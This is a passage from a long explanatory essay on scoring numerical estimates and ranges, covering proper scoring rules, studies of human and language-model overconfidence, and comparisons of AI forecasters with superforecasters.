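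Because the score is proper, the assistant's honest range has an expected score at least as good as that of any other range it could give, including the asker's. If the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, it can repeat her range and score the same as if it had abstained. So under this scoring, an assistant that judges its own uncertainty correctly never gains by abstaining. A case for abstention has to rest on something else, such as the assistant's ranges usually being too narrow, or harm that the score doesn't measure.

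The comparison between a range and "I don't know" assumes that a wrong range does harm in proportion to its distance from the truth on the log scale, and that someone who hears "I don't know" acts on her own beliefs. Both assumptions can fail. People may trust an assistant's range more than their own guess, so an organiser who would have called the caterer after hearing "I don't know" might just order 390 cups after reading "330 to 390". If the estimate is of a lift's capacity, the harm jumps when the load passes the limit instead of growing steadily with the error.

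To allow for greater harm, it is better to give abstentions a lower score than to increase the penalty for a miss. Changing the multiplier from 20 to 40 would make the best reply a 95% range, because 40 is 2/0.05. Abstentions could instead be scored using, for example, the range that the organiser would have after calling the caterer. Testers rarely know what each asker believes, so they have to choose a typical range. This choice has much the same effect as a confidence threshold, since a wider range encourages the assistant to answer rather than abstain.

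Testers can also report the percentage by which a reply lowers the abstention's score. With the averages in the table, "230 to 550" lowers it by 76% and "330 to 390" by 37%. Meteorologists call such figures skill scores. A perfect forecast scores 1, the reference forecast scores 0, and anything worse than the reference is negative. Renda and colleagues similarly divide a model's score by the score of an estimate from five data points. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even if the underlying score is, which makes skill scores better suited to reports than to rewards.

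### Scores for other kinds of estimate

An assistant can also give a single quantile, several ranges or a complete probability distribution. Related scores exist for each.

| What the assistant gives | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| A median or another single figure | Absolute error |
| One quantile, such as "430 cups will be enough with a probability of 75%" | Quantile loss |
| One range | Interval score |
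| A median and several ranges | Weighted interval score |
| A complete distribution | Continuous ranked probability score |

The quantile loss charges different amounts for values above and below the stated quantile. If q is the stated quantile at probability τ and y is the true value, the loss is

2τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and 2(1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.75, each missing cup adds 1.5 to the loss and each wasted cup adds 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio the organiser used to choose her order. The interval score adds two such losses, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, and divides the sum by α. For a range of 230 to 550 and a total of 420, the losses are 19 and 13, so the score is 32/0.1 = 320.

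There are other proper scores for quantiles, and two of them can rank the same forecasts differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that each is a mixture of simple scores for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more than 400 cups, where 400 is the threshold. If one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under all the proper scores. The paper recommends plotting the simple scores for all thresholds to check this.

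The weighted interval score combines the median m with K ranges:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × Sₖ] / (K + ½)

Here Sₖ is the interval score of range k. Suppose the assistant gives a median of 360 cups, a 50% range of 300 to 430 and a 90% range of 230 to 550. If people drink 420 cups, the score is (30 + 0.25 × 130 + 0.05 × 320)/2.5, or about 31 cups.

For a single figure, this score equals the absolute error, so a tester can use it to compare a plain answer with an estimate. The plain answer "360 cups" would score 60 if people drank 420. If they drank 360, it would score 0 and the estimate would score 19. If the assistant's beliefs are right, the estimate averages about 49 and the plain answer about 78.

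*EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts based on wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. The score can be split into a part for the width of the ranges and parts for forecasts that were too high or too low. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked each of its many forecasting teams for a median and 11 ranges.

Bracher and colleagues used this division to compare two models that forecast flu activity one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. Their ranges were similarly wide on average. One model's 80% ranges contained 88% of the true values, and the other's contained all of them. The first model's coverage was closer to 80%, but its average score was worse, 0.35 percentage points against 0.25, because its misses incurred large penalties.

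The same division can show whether a single range is overconfident. If a forecaster's beliefs are right and roughly normal on the scale used for scoring, penalties for misses make up about a fifth of the average score of their 90% ranges. For "230 to 550", penalties make up 0.22 of the average log score of 1.09, which is about a fifth. For "330 to 390", they make up 2.75 of 2.92, a clear sign that the range is too narrow.

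With many evenly spaced ranges, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The term in square brackets is 0 below the true value and 1 at or above it. The score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and one that was certain of the right answer. Renda and colleagues use this score because they ask models for a complete distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread.

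The main alternative for complete distributions is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to that outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 with a standard deviation of about 31 and the other centred on 80 with a standard deviation of about 27. If the outcome is 190, the first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gives 190 slightly more probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*).

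If these were forecasts of hospital beds needed, the second would have been more useful because its 95% quantile was 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first, although both were far too low. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may still be the better choice when a single badly wrong forecast would have serious consequences. Its penalty has no limit, and the score is minus infinity if the forecast gave zero probability to what happened.

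### Limits of these scores

A proper scoring rule gives an honest range the best score only on average. If the coffee estimate is right, the total will fall between 317 and 403 about 35% of the time, and the range of 330 to 390 will then get a better ordinary interval score than 230 to 550. One question is therefore poor evidence about which of two assistants gives better ranges. A fair comparison needs many questions, and both assistants should answer the same ones, because a lower average score could otherwise mean that one assistant had easier questions.

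People who train with these scores can find them discouraging. Greenberg found that users expected to gain points whenever their range contained the answer, and more points if the answer was near the middle. The interval score meets neither expectation, and one very bad guess can outweigh many good ones. He designed alternatives that meet both expectations and cap the loss, but they aren't proper. A cap can reward overconfidence, because once a miss is large enough to reach the cap, a larger miss loses no more points.

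The scores also don't reflect how bad an error is for the person who asked. If people drink 420 cups, the ranges 230 to 550 and 100 to 420 both score 320 on the ordinary scale. An organiser who used the first range to find her 75% quantile would order about 430 cups and waste ten. With the second, she would order about 275 and be 145 short, which she considers as bad as wasting 435.

Gerding, Reich and Rogers (2023) found a similar discrepancy in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. They used forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations to divide limited medical resources among regions, then scored each forecast by how much need its allocation left unmet. The resulting ranking could differ substantially from a ranking by weighted interval score. A tester who knows which decision an estimate will inform can reasonably score that decision directly. Most questions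 to a general assistant come without this information, so the interval score is a reasonable default.

These scores don't measure the quality of the reasoning. An assistant that assumes far too many coffee drinkers and far too few cups for each can still reach 230 to 550 because the errors cancel. It gets the same score as one with sound assumptions, but an organiser who corrects only the number of drinkers will make the estimate worse. A range with no calculation behind it can score just as well, so a tester has to check the assumptions separately.

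## How often models' ranges contain the true value

When researchers compare models' ranges with known answers, the ranges are usually far too narrow. Psychologists measured the same problem in people's ranges long before language models existed.

### People's ranges

*Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. The researchers asked IT professionals and students at UC San Diego for ranges about both the IT industry and the university, so each group knew one topic well and the other badly. On the topic they knew, people gave ranges with midpoints closer to the true value, which made the ranges more likely to contain it. But they also gave narrower ranges, which reduced that likelihood by about as much. An expert's range is therefore more informative than a novice's, but no more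 likely to contain the true value.

Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982) describes the best-known experiments. People gave 50% and 98% ranges, and both were too narrow. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips had already reviewed this and similar work in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). In a typical experiment, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges, when only 2% should have. When Pickhardt and Wallace repeated Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, 38% to 48% fell outside, and feedback never brought the figure below 30%. Some weather forecasters did much better. Their 75% ranges for the next day's highest temperature missed 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another, close to the intended 25%.

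Overconfidence comes partly from how the experimenter asks for a range. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman (2004) found people more overconfident when they gave one 80% range than when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each with 90% confidence, although the two requests should produce the same range. An essay by Mandelkern and a co-author cites one such comparison, in which the true value fell within the single range 39% of the time and between the separate bounds 57% of the time.

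Asking for probabilities instead of bounds seems to help more. In an experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, small groups of students answered 20 questions such as the population of Canada. One group gave the bounds of a 98% range, and 34% of the true values fell outside. Another group gave the probability that the true value exceeded each of five figures, and only 5% of the true values fell outside the ranges those answers implied. Each group had no more than nine people, but Haran found a similar advantage when people spread 100% of probability over a set of intervals covering every possible value. In a study quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, experts first chose a realistic range and then rated their confidence in it. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier results, according to the study.

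### Similar coverage at every stated level

*LLMs are Overconfident* reports a similar test of three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. The test used 500 Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average.

A 99% range should be wider than a 90% range for the same question, so it should contain the answer more often. But GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The researchers propose an explanation they call a perception tunnel, in which each range reflects only part of the model's overall belief about the quantity, as if that part were the whole.

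Let β be the share of the total probability in the slice, and let the slice start at a random quantile i. If the stated level is 1 − α, the model reports these quantiles of its full belief:

lower bound: i + β × α/2

upper bound: i + β × (1 − α/2)

The probability between the range's endpoints is β(1 − α), where 1 − α is the stated level. If the full belief is calibrated, coverage is β times the stated level, so even a 100% range has coverage of at most β.

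Suppose a model's full belief about the conference coffee matches the earlier estimate, with a 90% range of 230 to 550 cups. If β is 0.65 and the slice starts at the 10% quantile, the model will report a "90%" range of about 270 to 420 cups, which has a 58.5% chance of containing the total.

The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with this theory and with a simpler explanation, that the model gives about the same range whatever level the prompt specifies.

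| Stated level | Observed coverage | Perception tunnel with β = 0.65 | Same range at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Not tested | 33% | 62% |
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 62% |

With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move a coverage figure by two or three points, so these results can't show which of the two explanations is right. A test at the 50% level could, because the two explanations' predictions differ by almost 30 points there.

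Under the theory, a tester could also correct the ranges by asking for a 90% range many times, then taking the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds. The start of the slice varies evenly between 0 and 1 − β, so the 5% quantile of the lower bounds lies at 0.05(1 − β) + 0.05β = 0.05, which is the 5% quantile of the full belief. The researchers proved that this works for any β, but their main results include no test of it. It would fail if the full belief were wrong, because collecting more slices wouldn't correct that belief.

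One of their experiments suggests that GPT-4o-mini's ranges leave out values to which the model assigns some probability. Instead of asking for a range, they asked for a single power of ten and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer. Ranges built from these probabilities contained the true value 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three levels. These wider ranges improved the average interval score from 238 to 191 at the 99% level but worsened it from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level.

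### Statistics that models cannot recall

Olympiad questions and their answers are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Renda and colleagues avoided this problem by using statistics on randomly chosen subgroups. They defined each subgroup by up to three conditions, and discarded the statistic if the subgroup was too small or its average was too close to the whole dataset's average. Without the second rule, a model could do well by giving the familiar overall average every time.

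The final test has 178 statistics: 74 on health, 61 on company finance and 43 on jobs and salaries. Nineteen describe a whole dataset without conditions, so some of those may appear in the models' training data.

The researchers say the models' estimates are worth about five data points. They compared each model's continuous ranked probability score with that of an estimate based on data from five randomly chosen people, companies or jobs. If the ratio of the model's score to the other estimate's score is above 1, the model did worse.

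| Model | Company finance | Health | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

"Five data points" is therefore about right for company finance but too high for salaries. The smallest model often misread the units, which probably explains its worst result. On health, o4-mini's central estimate was closer than the five-person sample's about three times in four, but its average score was worse because it was usually a little better and occasionally much worse. A scoring rule should penalise those large errors. None of these models is recent. The score also combines errors in the centre of a range with errors in its width, so it does not show how often the ranges contained the true value.

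In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) computed 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, and asked eleven newer models for an estimate and a 95% range for each. Only 9% to 44% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value about 43% of the time, compared with under 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the same family.

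#### More reasoning and more refusals

The researchers ran nine of the models at up to three levels of reasoning effort. Across these models, more effort led to wider ranges relative to the estimate, but it did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value. The effect on the estimates themselves varied, as the table shows for six models.

| Model | No usable answer, low effort | No usable answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
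|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% | 22.2% | 77% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0% | 16% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0% | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 improved a lot with more effort, almost entirely between low and medium. DeepSeek-Reasoner seems to get four times worse with more effort, mainly because at low effort it usually hit its output limit before answering, and the few questions it finished were easier. Gemini 3 Pro's errors also rose mainly because it answered more of the hard questions.

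Most of the other unusable answers were refusals or requests for clarification, which Hobor and colleagues consider appropriate when a model has too little information. But coverage counts only the ranges a model gives, so a model can raise its coverage by declining the questions that are hardest for it. A fair comparison therefore needs both coverage and the share of questions answered. Claude Opus 4.5 had higher coverage than Haiku even though it answered almost every question.

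#### Web search

In a smaller experiment, four models could search the web. Their estimates were closer to the true value with search than without it in only 40% of cases. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but on so few questions that this could be chance.

These statistics do not appear in published sources, so a search is more likely to find a figure for a different group, year or definition, and the models may have relied too heavily on such figures. The researchers did not check this explanation, and they ran the experiment only at low effort. If the explanation is right, searching for last year's coffee consumption at the same conference should still help, but using a general article about coffee at conferences might make the estimate worse.

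#### Ranges around the wrong centre

On questions about how common health conditions and habits are, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. The models seem to give low estimates when they are uncertain. Widening their ranges equally on both sides is an inefficient way to include the true value, because most of the ranges that miss it are too low.

A range that contains the true value this rarely is not necessarily worse than "I don't know" if its centre is a good estimate. The range of 330 to 390 cups scored better than "I don't know" for an organiser who knew very little. If the coffee estimate is right, that range would contain the total only about 25% of the time, which is near the middle of the results that Hobor and colleagues found.

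### Ranges calculated from data

An assistant with a dataset and a computer can calculate a range instead of relying on judgment. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on this kind of analysis, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers generated artificial data about invented situations, such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion, using rules they had chosen, so they knew every effect exactly. The models wrote and ran their own code, and in some tasks had to give a 95% range for the size of an effect.

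The models' ranges contained the true effect 39% of the time overall, and GPT-6 Astra's did so 46% of the time. Astra was still the best of the twelve models at identifying questions the data could not settle, and on the harder of two exams it never answered when it should have abstained. Abstaining correctly and setting ranges of the right width therefore appear to be separate skills.

The researchers classed 72.5% of the ranges that missed the true value as well centred but too narrow. Half of these would have had to be at least 2.7 times as wide, around the same centre, to contain the true value. The typical factor was about 1.8 for the open model GLM 5.3, which had the best coverage, and 6 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B, which had the worst. In nearly all the remaining misses, the central estimate was itself too far off.

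Some of these cases were centred well only by a generous standard. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, about a seventh of that, with a range of −0.048 to 0.013. The researchers divide each error by one plus a measure of the quantity's scale, so they counted this as an error of about 9%, within their limit of 25%. The 72.5% therefore includes estimates of small effects that an analyst would call wrong.

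When the models could see every relevant variable directly, their ranges contained the true effect 79% of the time. In the hardest version, the researchers replaced some variables with very noisy measurements, and the figure fell to 29%. The models gave wider ranges for noisier data, but not nearly wide enough.

How the models calculated their ranges probably explains much of this. In 95% of the failed analyses, the model used a textbook formula or a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. Both methods measure how much the result would vary from sample to sample. Neither by itself accounts for systematic error caused by noisy measurements or a poorly chosen statistical model. But the successful analyses used much the same methods, so the choice of formula alone does not explain why some analyses failed.

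### Wide ranges that still miss

A wide range can also miss the true value. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict ranges for how well four algorithms would perform on 13 datasets. The algorithms are meant to identify which variables in a dataset influence others. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times on each dataset and checked whether each model's range contained the average result.

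The models' ranges contained the true average in 15.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 39.4%, and the other seven models were between 5.8% and 15.4%. The ranges missed this often even though they were 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals from the 100 runs. This is less strange than it looks, because those intervals show how precisely the runs measured the average, not how hard it is to predict for someone who has never run the algorithm.

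The researchers also report that randomly drawn ranges contained the average 36.5% of the time, more often than the ranges from seven of the models. But random ranges are wide. If both ends are random points between 0 and 1, the range covers a third of the scale on average and contains a value x with probability 2x(1 − x), which is 50% for a value in the middle. A practitioner would learn nothing from such a range, and the interval score would be a better basis for comparison. It is also unclear how often the models' ranges should have contained the average, because the researchers describe asking for ranges without stating a confidence level and then averaged the answers to three differently worded prompts.

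The models' ranges contained the true value 17.7% of the time on well-known datasets, which appear in many published papers, and 11.7% of the time on new ones the researchers generated. On the new datasets, the rate fell from 20.3% for the smallest network of variables to 6.2% for the largest. This fits the researchers' view that the models partly recall published results and have little else to reason from. Under the four conditions for an estimable quantity, the models may have lacked usable parts or comparable cases. An assistant in that position should say so or run the algorithm.

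### Why the results differ

Models can do much better when the tester fixes the width of the range. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told eleven models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death. Each model also gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from American life tables.

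| Models | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The reasoning models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfectly calibrated on average, although they are older than most of the models Hobor and colleagues tested. The form of the question may explain their good calibration, since people also do better when they give probabilities for values that someone else has chosen. But it may also be because life expectancy is unusually well documented. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to ask the same models for 90% ranges on the same questions.

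Overconfidence also depends on difficulty. When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models estimated their chance of success at 34.2% on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. On the easiest versions, they tended to be underconfident. People show the same pattern, and a likely reason is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A test of hard questions will therefore show more overconfidence than a mixed one, even for the same model.

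Newer and larger models generally give better ranges, though the comparisons are uneven. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was well above GPT-5.5's on the artificial data, and Qin and Andriushchenko found coverage of up to 79.1% for 90% ranges on future events. Some of the differences between tests come from the stated confidence level, because a model that gives much the same ranges at every level will look worse against a target of 99% than against one of 90%.

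Errors in the reference answers can explain only a small part of the shortfall. About 5% of the REALFP Fermi questions in the audit had suspicious reference answers. If the same share of the Olympiad answers were wrong, perfectly calibrated 99% ranges would still have coverage of about 94%, compared with the 65% that the small models reached. Coverage was even lower in the tests with artificial data, where every true value is exact.

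Vague questions are harder to rule out as a reason for misses. One example from Hobor and colleagues asks what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", a personality trait. The answer depends on the researchers' cut-off for "extremely high", which the question as quoted doesn't specify. A model might know a good deal about Germans and still miss because it assumed a different cut-off. An assistant could tell a user which cut-off it was assuming, but a test that accepts only three numbers doesn't allow that.

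## What forecasting shows about estimates and ranges

Questions about the future avoid most of these problems. No model can have memorised next month's gasoline price, and a well-written question names the source that will be used to settle it. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a forecasting website's report on its 2026 tournament for AI systems, gives the example of the average price of regular gasoline in the United States in April, which official statistics later put at $4.103 a gallon. Writing such questions is still hard, and the organisers annulled 30 of the 327 they asked.

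The cleanest way to test a model's forecasts is to ask for them before the event, but this means waiting months for the results. Researchers therefore often use past events, with models trained before those events and a search tool that should return only pages published before them. Newer pages can still slip through. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches the best human forecasters, reports that the developers of one system found such leaks in 1.65% of its search results.

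### Ranges for a thousand future quantities

QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, applies this method to ranges. It contains 1,000 numerical questions based on news articles, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover subjects such as politics, transport, crime and sport. The researchers chose eleven models whose training data ended before September 2025 and asked for 90% ranges in three settings:

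- The model sees only the question.
- It also gets a short background text.
- It can also search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, as often as it likes.

No model reached 90% coverage. The table shows results for eight of them with search.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
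| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even the best model missed about twice as often as it should have. Chance could move each figure by two or three points, far too little to explain the shortfall but enough to change the order of the leading models. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

Background text usually improved the ranges, and search helped the weaker open models most. GPT-5.1 may not have gained from search, since its coverage was between 76% and 78% with background text alone.

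Qin and Andriushchenko print three example questions, and two of them had public answers before September 2025, although the design is meant to exclude such questions. One is about how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. The answer, $300 billion, comes from a United Nations agreement of November 2024. The other is about the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, which newspapers had reported by July. If many of the 1,000 questions are like this, coverage on questions that were still open is lower than the table shows.

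#### Large numbers

The models' ranges contained the true value less often as that value rose. Most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Several models were below 50% for these larger values. In the experiments on splitting estimates into parts, people also judged very large numbers badly.

The interval score on the log scale was also worst for these large numbers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 23.7 on them, about what it would score if every range missed by a factor of three. A few very large errors could produce the same average. If a model answers in thousands when the question asks for single units, its range misses by a factor of 1,000, which adds about 138 points to its score for that question. The published results don't show whether moderate misses or very large ones were more common.

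#### More reasoning

The researchers also varied how much four models reasoned before answering, this time with background text but no search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | Not available | 65.0% |

Only Opus 4.5 improved much. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect of effort on coverage in their test of obscure statistics, so more reasoning at best partly corrects narrow ranges. It seems to help more with overall accuracy. Metaculus ran eight models at standard and high effort, and all eight scored better at high effort.

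#### Wider ranges for harder questions

A good forecaster gives wider ranges when a question is harder. Qin and Andriushchenko report that all the models did this, based on finding that their ranges were wider when the midpoint was further from the truth. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which produces some of this pattern automatically. Suppose people drink 360 cups at the conference, and two models answer "230 to 550" and "2,300 to 5,500". Each range's upper bound is 2.4 times its lower bound, so the models express the same uncertainty. But after dividing by 360, the second range looks ten times as wide, only because it is ten times too high.

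Search behaviour gives clearer evidence that models didn't widen their ranges enough on hard questions. A model's range contained the true value about 86% of the time when it searched once, but 65% of the time when it searched five times. The extra searches probably didn't cause the drop, since models search more when a question is hard, but wide enough ranges would have prevented it.

#### Ranges that nobody asked for

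Models sometimes give a range without being asked for one. When asked to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It specified that these figures were for the metropolitan area and offered to estimate the city alone. This is close to an ideal reasoned estimate, but it doesn't include the probability that the population will fall within the range.

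In another experiment, when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those ranges weren't necessarily overconfident, because they weren't presented as 90% ranges. But the results suggest that an unlabelled range from such a model will miss the true value about one time in three.

The current models GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges when the stated confidence level was higher, whereas GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed in the Olympiad test. The three current models still didn't widen their ranges enough, and the shortfall was largest at the 95% level.

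### What rounding costs

An assistant can avoid false precision by using words such as "likely" instead of numbers, but this loses information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured the loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and recommended adding numerical probabilities to verbal descriptions. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

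They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Friedman and colleagues then rounded every forecast and scored it again. With two steps, anything below 50% became 25% and anything above became 75%, which is about all a reader learns from "we believe this will happen". Three steps correspond to low, medium and high confidence. They also tested seven equal steps and the seven official phrases that American intelligence analysts use, such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. The table shows how much each kind of rounding worsened the Brier score on average. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

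| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The very large percentages for superforecasters come mainly from questions on which they were nearly certain and right. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 25% raises their score from 0.0004 to 0.0625 (lower is better). The new score is more than 150 times as high but still good. On the median question, rounding to two steps worsened superforecasters' scores by 142%.

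For most forecasters, using the official phrases instead of exact numbers reduces accuracy by less than 1%. So "likely" is almost as good as a number if readers know that it means 55% to 80% and take the middle of that range, as the calculation assumes. In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took that to mean the odds were favourable.

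An assistant and its user share no official scale for words like "likely", so the assistant should give the number, with or without a word beside it. For the conference coffee, an amount that will "likely be enough" could be anything from about 370 to 450 cups on the intelligence scale, and the organiser would have to know the scale to work that out. This counts against the advice in OpenAI's 2025 Spec to leave out percentages unless someone asks, at least when a decision depends on the answer.

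An assistant has little reason to give estimates more precise than round percentages. By a cautious measure, the average superforecaster's forecasts distinguished about eleven levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. About three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of 5%. An assistant that says "73.4%" therefore implies more precision than most of these forecasters showed.

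Rounding can even help overconfident forecasters. When the researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities to seven equal steps, the score on the median question improved slightly. An overconfident model might benefit too, but the tournament included only human forecasters.

### Models against skilled forecasters

Superforecasters are also the usual human standard for AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market questions, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In April, superforecasters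 still led the best AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

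The market questions also come with a strong hint, because both people and models see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that repeating this price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The Institute's baseline models scored about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, while answering 50% every time scores 50. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

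Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems each season. To score the AI team, it divides the probability that team gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

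| Season | Score of the ten best AI systems against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that the latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. But four of the ten individual professionals still beat every AI system.

For numerical questions, Metaculus collects a full probability distribution, its closest format to a range. In spring 2026, Metaculus found the AI team slightly ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51). But the numerical result rests on only 21 questions, and it excludes the very worst forecasts because the site rejects distributions that put almost no probability inside the permitted bounds.

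The leading systems are more complex than an ordinary assistant. Many run several searches and combine the forecasts of several models. In spring 2026, the best system that used one simple prompt came 18th out of 173.

The form of the question is one likely reason AI systems can match skilled forecasters even though models' 90% ranges so often miss the true value. ForecastBench has models estimate the probability of a given event, while QuantSightBench has them choose the bounds of a range, a task on which people are also badly overconfident. Qin and Andriushchenko tested no human forecasters, so their results can't show whether superforecasters' 90% ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.

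### Habits of good forecasters

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned forecasters to a training module lasting less than an hour or to no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training in each of four years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes what the module taught, including comparing a case with similar past cases and averaging estimates when several are available.

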